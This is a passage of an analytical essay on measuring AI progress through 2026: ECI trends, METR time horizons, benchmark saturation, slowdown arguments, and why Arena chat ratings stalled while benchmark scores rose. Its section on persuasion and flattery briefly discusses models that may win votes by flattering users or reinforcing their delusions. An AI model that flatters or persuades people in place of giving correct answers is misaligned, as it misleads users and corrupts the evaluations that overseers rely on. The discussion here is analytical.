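That contrast exaggerates how much reasoning added to the rate of progress. The slower line begins with GPT-4, which scored 3 points above the line when it came out and kept its lead for almost a year. If the line is refitted to only the other nine record-setters without extended reasoning, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it rises by about 11 points a year, so more than half of the difference between 6 and 14 comes from including GPT-4. The early date of the break, five months before the first reasoning model, is consistent with this. Epoch AI also counts every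 model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the rate of 6 points a year applies to 2023 and 2024 and cannot show how fast models without reasoning would be improving now.

### Steady or accelerating in 2026?

Epoch AI fitted its 14-point line to the thirteen reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026, so two models that set records later can be used to test it. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra's score, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's.

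| Record-setter | Date | ECI | Trend at that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.5 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 | +1 |
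| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 174 | 168 | +6 |

Up to September the points follow the line closely, so progress over that period is better described as steady. Fable 5.2 is well above the line, at the top of the 90% prediction interval for mid-November (164 to 174). One model in twenty should score above such an interval by chance, so a single score at its edge is weak evidence of a new acceleration.

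The ECI frontier gained 10 points in the year ending 22 November 2024, 16 in the following year and 21 in the year ending 22 November 2026. Without Fable 5.2, the last gain would be about 13 points, smaller than the previous year's.

The score of 174 may also not be fully comparable with the older ones, because Epoch AI has replaced its earlier fitting method with a Bayesian one (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The September data still have bootstrapped intervals, so the switch probably came later. Ordinary revisions seem to be small. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison. A revision of that size wouldn't remove a 6-point lead over the trend.

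Fable 5.2 also took first place, with 65 points, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Arena.

ECI scores have risen among more than just the record-setters. This table uses each company's best model in the September data, which end in mid-August.

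| Company | Gain in 2025 | Gain from January to mid-August 2026 | 2026 gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.4 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Google | 17.9 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | 15.7 | 12.5 | 20.3 |
| xAI | 16.2 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| Meta | 4.1 | 22.1 | 35.9 |
| **Average of the five** | 13.2 | 10.9 | 17.7 |
| **Average without Meta** | 15.5 | 8.1 | 13.2 |

Excluding Meta, which was recovering from a poor 2025, the companies improved slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Google accounts for much of this slowdown, and the data end before it released Gemini 4. On Arena, the same four companies' average gain fell by about three quarters.

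Some newer models score higher than earlier ones on one scale but lower on the other. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scores 6.6 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the ECI, and their intervals don't overlap, but it scores 12 points lower on Arena.

### What one number leaves out

The ECI treats capability as a single quantity, although models improve unevenly. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The overall leader can therefore depend on how many benchmarks of each type the index includes. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers and estimates four separate skills, because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for models.

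The choice of subjects matters more when judging whether progress has slowed. In Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, the three measures that had accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies have targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that can't be checked this way.

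WeirdML V2, the only measure that showed no acceleration, is also a programming test, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up because companies have not trained models for such restricted conditions.

The newest scores are also less certain than those of 2025. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.8 for o1. Fable 5's interval is wider partly because its score is well above both anchors, while o1's is between them. Half a year of progress at the trend rate is 7 points, so the index can't reliably detect a change over a few months.

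### METR's time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures progress by the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures a model's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On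 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon grows exponentially, so METR gives its rate as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its original tasks with a larger set:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
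|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates.)

Later start dates give faster growth, as expected if progress sped up. In Epoch AI's fit to METR's original data, growth accelerates by 40% in October 2024. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

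The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, the measured time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though the models had not changed. Style control similarly changed Arena's measured rates of past progress.

METR's series is inconclusive for 2026 because its tasks are too easy for the best models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of those. The other times are estimates. When a model completes most of the long tasks, its 50% length is greater than that of nearly all the tasks, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the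 fitted curve.

The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its horizon is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans about two doublings, or six to nine months of progress at recent rates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A copy of its tracker from August lists no newer measurement, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 has a horizon. The series therefore contains almost no measurements from the months when Arena's top rating did not change.

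### Benchmarks that go from near zero to near full marks

Some of the most striking evidence of progress comes from hard tests that earlier models failed almost completely and later models nearly solved. One is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Epoch AI's fitted curve for it gives an expected score of 2% at GPT-4's level of capability and 97% at Claude Fable 5's.

Such a curve looks like a leap followed by a plateau even when capability rises at a constant rate. The next table applies Epoch AI's published slopes to a hypothetical frontier that gains 14 ECI points every year. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and both have a difficulty of 145.4.

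| Year | ECI | ARC-AGI | Gain | WeirdML | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.5% | | 12% | |
| 1 | 134 | 8% | 8 | 29% | 17 |
| 2 | 148 | 63% | 55 | 55% | 26 |
| 3 | 162 | 97% | 34 | 79% | 24 |
| 4 | 176 | 99.8% | 3 | 92% | 13 |

Judged by ARC-AGI alone, frontier models would seem to make almost no progress in the first year, very rapid progress in the second and none in the fourth. WeirdML scores rise more gradually, so they give a less distorted picture of the same frontier.

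Small errors also matter far more when a benchmark score is near 0% or 100%. On ARC-AGI, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points at a score of 50% and about 1.6 at 97%. A few faulty questions can therefore hide a large difference between two models that score near 100%. This is one reason Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

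Scores in the middle of the range are more informative, but they leave out cost and speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 47% less time per task in OpenAI's simulations.

### The case for a slowdown since 2024

People were publicly arguing that progress was slowing well before Arena's flat stretch. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had levelled off. These accounts came from people close to the work and concerned the method behind most of the progress until then.

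OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the ECI largely supports the reports about it. In Epoch AI's extended data, GPT-4 is 21 points above InstructGPT, a model based on GPT-3 that came out fourteen months earlier, though InstructGPT's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 80 to 110. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and is only 11 points above it. GPT-4.5 also scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

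The reports were a poor guide to progress at the frontier, however, because companies had found another way to improve their models. In the year after November 2024, the best ECI score rose by 16 points, more than in the year before. GPT-4.5 also did much better with Arena's voters than on benchmarks, raising the top Arena rating by 33 points, one of the largest jumps in the record.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 caused a second wave of disappointment. Many users had expected an improvement as large as the one GPT-4 had brought but found a modest one, and some asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had long criticized the industry's reliance on ever larger models, called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

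GPT-5 was indeed a small step, scoring only 2.5 ECI points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But it scored 24 points above GPT-4 and was almost exactly on the trend line for its date. METR's measurements show a similar pattern. GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes was 1.8 times that of o3, released sixteen weeks before. That implies a doubling time of about 137 days, close to the average since 2023. Companies now release models so often that each one can be a disappointing improvement on the last even when the yearly rate of progress is steady.

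*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that share many times over in a short period, which is impossible once the share reaches half. The ECI shows no such slowdown up to November 2026, and METR's data are too sparse to show one. The forecast also covers 2027, so it could still prove correct.

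Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a different objection in September 2026. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores were rising quickly. The later ECI record doesn't refute this, because the index could rise on mathematics and programming tests while performance on open-ended research stayed the same. Epoch AI's warning about tasks without automatic checks is consistent with that possibility. METR also found that its agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Later data have weakened Naam's reading less than any other part of the case, but it rests on one company's tasks, and a test that is too hard or too easy can also produce flat results.

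In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued more broadly that scale alone would not produce reliable systems that reason well. If the wall meant that benchmark scores would stop rising, the 48 ECI points gained since GPT-4 contradict it. Reliability is harder to judge. If models were becoming more capable but not more reliable, the length of task they complete 80% of the time should grow more slowly than the length they complete 50% of the time. METR finds very similar trends for both, but its tasks are cleaner than most real work, so this doesn't show that models have become equally dependable elsewhere.

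The table sets out the estimates, including the one that points to no progress.

| Measure | Period | Estimated change of rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, one break | December 2021 to December 2025 | From 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024 | Few and very uncertain early scores |
| ECI, by type of model | March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year without extended reasoning, 14 with it | GPT-4's long lead flattens the slower line |
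| ECI, twelve-month gains | November 2024 to November 2026 | From 16 points to 21, or to about 13 without Fable 5.2 | One model decides the direction |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2019 to November 2025 | Doubling every 196 days over the whole period, every 89 days since 2024 | Too few long tasks to measure the models of 2026 |
| Epoch AI's combined mathematics index | 2023 to early 2026 | Two to three times as fast for reasoning models | Covers only answers that a computer can check |
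| WeirdML V2 | 2023 to early 2026 | No change found | Only about a year of data before reasoning models |
| ARC-AGI | 2023 to 2026 | None can be estimated | Scores near 0% or 100% hide the rate |
| OpenAI's research tasks, as Naam reads them | Up to September 2026 | Flat | One company's tasks and one reading of them |

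## Why preference ratings could flatten while capability rises

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, never led the index, and the record was 156 when it came out, so Astra is at least about 10 points ahead of it. That is more than eight months of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year. Yet users' votes put Opus 4.6 ahead on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November, with 1,503 points. Astra had at most 1,493 and was outside the top fifteen.

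Astra also set the record on ARC-AGI-3, so its high score isn't limited to the ECI. In ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves and plan how to reach a goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup.

There are five main explanations for the mismatch, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
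|---|---|
| Most prompts are too easy to separate good models | The top rating rises faster on hard prompts, and ties become more common |
| Voters can't tell which difficult answer is right | Gains are larger where voters can check the result, and experts see larger gains than voters do |
| Companies now train for coding and long tasks, not chat | Agent leaderboards keep rising while the text leaderboard is flat |
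| Votes reward persuasion or flattery | Models with high ratings for their benchmark scores are unusually persuasive |
| Everyday chat is improving more slowly | Gains are small on all ordinary chat prompts, whoever judges |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A factor that explains Astra's low rank can also explain the slow rise of the top rating in 2026 only if its effect has grown since 2025.

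### Prompts that are too easy

Every leading model can answer many of the questions that people type into a chatbot. Suppose voters can't tell two answers apart on a share s of prompts, and the better model wins with probability p on the rest. On the first group each model wins half the time, so the overall win rate is

w = s/2 + (1 − s)p

A true lead of 200 points means p = 0.76. If s = 0.5, then w = 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only 92 points.

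| True lead | Measured lead if s = 0.5 | Measured lead if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 | 49 | 19 |
| 200 | 92 | 36 |
| 400 | 151 | 57 |
| Unlimited | 191 | 70 |

The last row shows the lead of a model that wins every battle in which voters can see a difference. For small leads, the measured lead is about (1 − s) times the true lead.

A constant share of easy prompts shrinks every gain by about the same proportion, so the share would have to rise to make progress appear to slow down. The top rating gained 99 points in the year to November 2025 and 41 in the following year. If the true gain was the same in both years and 50% of prompts were easy in the first, about 79% must have been easy in the second.

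A rise of that size should be visible in the votes, because people who see no difference can choose "tie". The share of ordinary ties didn't change between 2023 and 2024 in the pairs that Chen and colleagues followed. A count for 2025 and 2026 would have to exclude battles inside ordinary chats, because Arena uses only decisive votes from those. To measure how much more often easy prompts end in ties, analysts could use Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public dataset of 128,287 Arena prompts with vote results. They would have to compare groups of prompts, because almost no prompt in the dataset recurs with a different pair of models.

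Arena's recent ratings count against a large rise in s. Battles inside ordinary chats have made its prompts harder on average since May 2026, which should have increased the measured gains, but the top rating rose by only one point between early February and late September.

### Gains on harder prompts

Arena publishes separate ratings for several kinds of prompt. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes the Hard Prompts category as users' prompts that are more complex and demanding than usual. The Expert category is narrower and harder. The next table compares the gains of the best model in each category up to autumn 2025. The Hard Prompts ratings come from Arena's list of 16 October 2025, and the Expert ratings from that of 5 November.

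| Prompts | From GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | From o1 to the best model of autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 52 |
| Hard Prompts | 114 | 71 |
| Expert | 142 | 105 |

In the first period, progress was about as fast on Hard Prompts as on all prompts. After o1, the rates diverged across categories. The overall rate stayed at 16 or 17 points a quarter, while the rate on Expert prompts rose from about 20 to 34. We would expect this if a growing share of ordinary prompts had become too easy.

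The 105-point gain is uncertain because it depends on the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only 562 votes on Expert prompts and a margin of ±26 points. Using the second-placed model, Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking), lowers the gain to 88. Both models are from Anthropic, so some of the extra gain may reflect a strength particular to that company's models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led o1 by 47 points on all prompts, 49 on Hard Prompts and 66 on Expert prompts, and the differences between these leads are within the margins of error.

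Two OpenAI models show more clearly how much the prompts matter. GPT-5 is about 13 points above GPT-4.5 on the ECI, but voters on the main leaderboard slightly preferred GPT-4.5:

| Prompts | GPT-5 (High) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,437 | 1,443 | −6 |
| Hard Prompts | 1,449 | 1,434 | +15 |
| Expert | 1,460 | 1,425 | +35 |

The lead on Expert prompts has a margin of error of about ±29 points, but its direction matches the benchmarks. So a mismatch like Astra's already existed in 2025, and it disappeared when the questions were hard enough.

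However, easy prompts can't explain GPT-5's negative lead in the first row. If voters see no difference on some prompts and prefer GPT-5 on the rest, its lead shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Voters must have preferred GPT-4.5 on many ordinary prompts. Easy prompts could likewise hide Astra's superiority on difficult problems, but they can't explain why it is at least 10 points behind Opus 4.6.

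### Software questions and web applications

The 2026 results fit the easy-prompt explanation less well. In Arena's separate ranking for software and IT questions on 22 November, based on about a third of all text votes, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,549 points and Opus 4.6 (High) had 1,537. The frontier therefore gained 12 points on software questions after February, compared with 24 on all prompts. If the overall gain is roughly an average across subjects, the gain on everything except software was about 30 points.

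If software questions are harder than average, the explanation predicts the opposite. The difference could be chance. Carbon is a recent model that had 4,403 votes in late October, and even if that number has since doubled, its rating on software questions would still have a margin of error of about ±10 points.

Another possibility is that most software questions in a chat are easy for current models. Comparing Carbon with other models supports this:

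| Model | Carbon's lead on all prompts | Carbon's lead on software |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 78 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 79 | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 24 | 12 |

Carbon's lead over the weakest model is almost as large on software as on all prompts, but its lead over the strongest ones is only about half as large on software. This could be because good models all answer the typical coding question well while small models still fail, or because companies such as Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, concentrated on coding. The pattern is only suggestive, because an error in Carbon's software rating would shift the whole last column.

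Astra, which leads on benchmarks, does a little better when only votes on software are counted. It ranks 15th with 1,527 points, still 10 points behind Opus 4.6.

Larger programming tasks separate models better. On Arena's WebDev leaderboard, two models each build a web application for the same request. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, doing well requires an appealing application that works as the user intended. The top score was 1,511 on 9 January 2026 (LMArena, *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2026). An Anthropic model led with 1,567 by 12 February (Arena, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) led with the same score on 5 June (Arena, 2026).

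| | 9 January | 12 February | 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top WebDev score | 1,511 | 1,567 | 1,567 |
| Top text rating | 1,486 | 1,503 | 1,503 |

Over these five months the WebDev leader gained 56 points and the text leader 17, so progress was faster on the harder tasks. But all of the WebDev gain came before mid-February, after which the top scores on both leaderboards were flat for almost four months. The WebDev scores come from lists published at different times. The February leader had only 1,625 votes and a margin of ±17, so its score may have been too high at first, which would hide a later gain.

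### Voters who can't check the answer

Two answers may differ in quality without the voter noticing. If a voter picks the worse answer by mistake in a share e of battles, the better model's win rate is

w = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

This is the easy-prompt formula with s = 2e. If voters are wrong in a quarter of battles, a 200-point lead therefore shrinks to 92 points, the same as if half the prompts were too easy.

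The expert check in Arena's founding paper gives a rough estimate of e. Two of the experts preferred the stronger model 6 to 8 percentage points more often than Arena's users did. If the experts were always right, the users were wrong in 8 to 10% of battles. Errors at that rate would shrink small leads by 15 to 21%. The real error rate could be lower, because experts also make mistakes and the users who wrote the prompts know best what they wanted.

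That experiment compared a strong model with a much weaker one. Choosing between two strong answers to a hard question is probably more difficult, so e may have grown as models improved. But if e started at 10%, voters would now have to be wrong in a third of all battles for a constant true gain to produce the drop from 99 points a year to 41.

The Expert category provides some evidence against this explanation. Expert questions should be the hardest to judge, so voters' mistakes should shrink the gaps there the most. Yet up to 2025 the gaps were larger than on ordinary prompts. People who ask expert questions may know enough to judge the answers. The WebDev results fit the explanation better, since anyone can try an application and see whether its buttons work.

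Repeating the expert check with current models would settle much of this with little effort. Voters' ratings imply that Carbon should win 53.4% of its battles against Opus 4.6. If experts saw a lead of 100 points, they would prefer Carbon 64% of the time. Telling these two rates apart with an 80% chance of success would take about 170 decisive judgements, close to the 160 battles that Chiang and colleagues used.

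Like easy prompts, random mistakes can shrink a lead but not reverse it, as long as voters are right more often than wrong. Astra could fall behind a worse model only if voters made systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones.

### Training for coding and long tasks

A chat battle usually tests one answer at a time. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task, may work for an hour and take hundreds of steps. If companies have focused on agents, their newer models could be much more capable without writing better chat answers.

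Companies' public statements give some support to the idea, although they describe products more than training. OpenAI presented Astra as better at following a changing task without losing track of the original request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can ask the user a question and continue working while it waits for the reply. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that Meta would "index primarily on the products", a remark that Willison (2025) quotes. He was explaining why the released version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had not tuned for Arena, ranked below the experimental one. (Meta's newer Muse models rank high on Arena anyway.)

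Arena's own agent leaderboard is better evidence. According to LMArena's changelog, it opened on 4 June 2026 and uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to retry. Users bring their own tasks, including software engineering and financial analysis. Arena estimates each model's "net improvement", meaning how much better sessions go because the agent uses that model instead of another. This estimate separates the model's contribution from that of other components, such as the tools.

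The first agent results Arena published differed greatly from its text ranking. The text ranks below are from 8 April and come from *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), where the bank MUFG copied Arena's list.

| Model | Text rank | Net improvement | Agent rank, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 and 2 (two versions) | +8.1% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | +1.4% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | 6 | +8.9% | 3 |
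| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | −9.2% | 16 |
| GLM 5.1 | 14 | +3.4% | 8 |

OpenAI's models did better as agents, and Google's did better in chat. The pattern still held in November, when OpenAI had six of the top fifteen places on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on programming tasks, but none of the top fifteen on the text leaderboard.

| Model | Coding Index | Rank | Text rating | Rank |
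|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1 | 1,502 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 7 | 1,527 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 8 | at most 1,493 | below 15 |

Fable 5.2 leads the second-placed model in agentic coding by 107 points, and it also leads the ECI, which uses different units. In chat, though, it is slightly behind Opus 4.6. A typical coding task with Fable 5.2 takes an hour and costs $33.11, while a typical text prompt costs $0.24. A single chat answer reveals little about how well a model can use an hour of work.

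Astra's position is harder to explain this way. It is eighth on the Coding Index, just behind Carbon, so its lead on benchmarks doesn't appear in Arena's agent results either. This is partly because the index also covers praise and complaints, how well the model responds to corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. On task completion alone, Astra is fifth with 1,298 points, slightly ahead of Carbon and 48 points behind the leader.

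Measures of agentic work also rose while the top text rating was flat. GDPval-AA compares models on professional tasks done with web access and a command line. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) was 1,667 on 18 March 2026, and by 3 June Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890. A shift in the scale could explain part of that 223-point rise. But Opus 4.8 also led the second-ranked model in June by 121 points, which corresponds to winning two out of three comparisons. On Arena's text leaderboard, Opus 4.8 is 21 points below Opus 4.6.

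The top score on Arena's agent leaderboard also rose, from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 (High) in June to +12.2% for Claude Opus 5 (High) on 13 August (Arena, 2026) and +20.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) in October, when Astra scored +15.2%. These scores aren't fully comparable. GPT-5.5 (High) itself fell to +7.7% by August, so the leader's real gain since June was more than the 1.5 points between the published scores. On 30 September, Arena began to reward models that need fewer corrections, which it expected to benefit the newest models, and in October it redefined the command-line signal. Some of the rise between August and October therefore comes from these changes in method.

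Tuning for chat seems to raise text ratings. A chat version of GPT-5.2 ranked eighth on the text leaderboard in April. GPT-5.2 (High), a version of the same generation that spends longer on reasoning, ranked 108th in November. As newer models arrived between those dates, Gemini 3 Pro fell from fifth to 24th and Gemini 3 Flash from tenth to 50th, so the chat version of GPT-5.2 would probably still have ranked far above GPT-5.2 (High) in November. If a chat version of Astra ranked far above the original on the text leaderboard, that would be strong evidence that the original's low rank comes from how OpenAI trained it and not from the limits of voting.

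### Persuasion and flattery

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. They infer this from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but the findings they cite concern private testing and unequal access to Arena's data, not persuasion. They also cite evidence that length, citations and formatting can sway language models acting as judges, regardless of whether an answer is correct. Arena's style-control results are more relevant because they show that human voters favour longer answers.

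Others have pointed to models released in 2025 that scored above an earlier trend line, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions. This is very little evidence that the high ratings and the poor test results are connected. The trend line almost certainly described open-weight models, so scoring above it needs no special explanation, and the remaining evidence is two models with high ratings and poor results on one test.

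GPT-4o is a better example. Some users asked for it back after GPT-5 replaced it, and its March 2025 version was still 101st on the text leaderboard in November 2026, ahead of GPT-5 (High) at 113th. In the autumn 2025 lists, the two were level on Hard Prompts (1,448 and 1,449), but GPT-5 was 42 points ahead on Expert prompts. Whatever voters like about GPT-4o counts for less when the question is difficult. It could be flattery, but a warm tone or clear explanations would have the same effect, and those are real qualities in everyday conversation.

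Growing persuasiveness should raise ratings, which is the main problem with using it to explain the slowdown. If models become better at winning votes without becoming more useful, the top rating rises faster than their usefulness. Like the boost from private testing, persuasion could produce a slowdown only if it had contributed a lot before and then stopped growing or shrank. For example, if better answers add 15 points a quarter and growing persuasiveness adds 10, the measured gain is 25 points. That gain falls to 15 when persuasiveness stops growing, and to 5 if companies then make their models less flattering and this lowers ratings by 10 points a quarter.

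Something like this may have happened if companies reduced flattery in 2026, but no one has measured how much persuasion contributed to ratings in 2025 or 2026. An analyst could do so using prompts with checkable answers, by counting how often each model's wrong answers beat a rival's correct ones. If persuasion inflated earlier ratings, this should happen often for the leading models of 2025 and less often for those of 2026.

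### A real slowdown in everyday chat

If someone asks for a short email and can't tell two models' drafts apart, the newer model is no better for that purpose, however well it does on mathematics. Easy prompts are therefore partly a cause of slower progress in everyday chat, not just a flaw in how Arena measures it. Companies' shift towards agents is also partly a cause. But if voters overlook errors, chat may be improving faster than the ratings suggest.

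Some newer models have lower chat ratings than older ones, which is the best evidence that the slowdown in chat is real. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both have lower text ratings than Opus 4.6, although Opus 5 is clearly ahead of it on the ECI. Opus 5.5 is 4 points above Opus 4.6 on all prompts and 3 points below it on software questions. Easy prompts and random mistakes would push such differences towards zero, but they couldn't give a better chat model the lower rating. Either these models were no better at chat, or voters systematically favour something other than quality. The first explanation is simpler and fits what companies say they are working on. It also fits other rankings, since Meta's Muse Wonder is fourth for text but Artificial Analysis places it 14th for agentic knowledge work.

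This is not yet strong evidence, because every measure of everyday chat quality considered here comes from Arena's voters. Distinguishing a real slowdown from a systematic bias in the votes would require an independent measure, such as having experts blindly judge responses to ordinary prompts.

Chat has also not reached a ceiling. Google's Gemini 4 models ended the flat stretch by raising the top text rating 20 points in about a month, which would have been very difficult if ordinary prompts had become too easy for any model to stand out. The jump is easier to explain if most companies had been putting their effort into areas other than chat.
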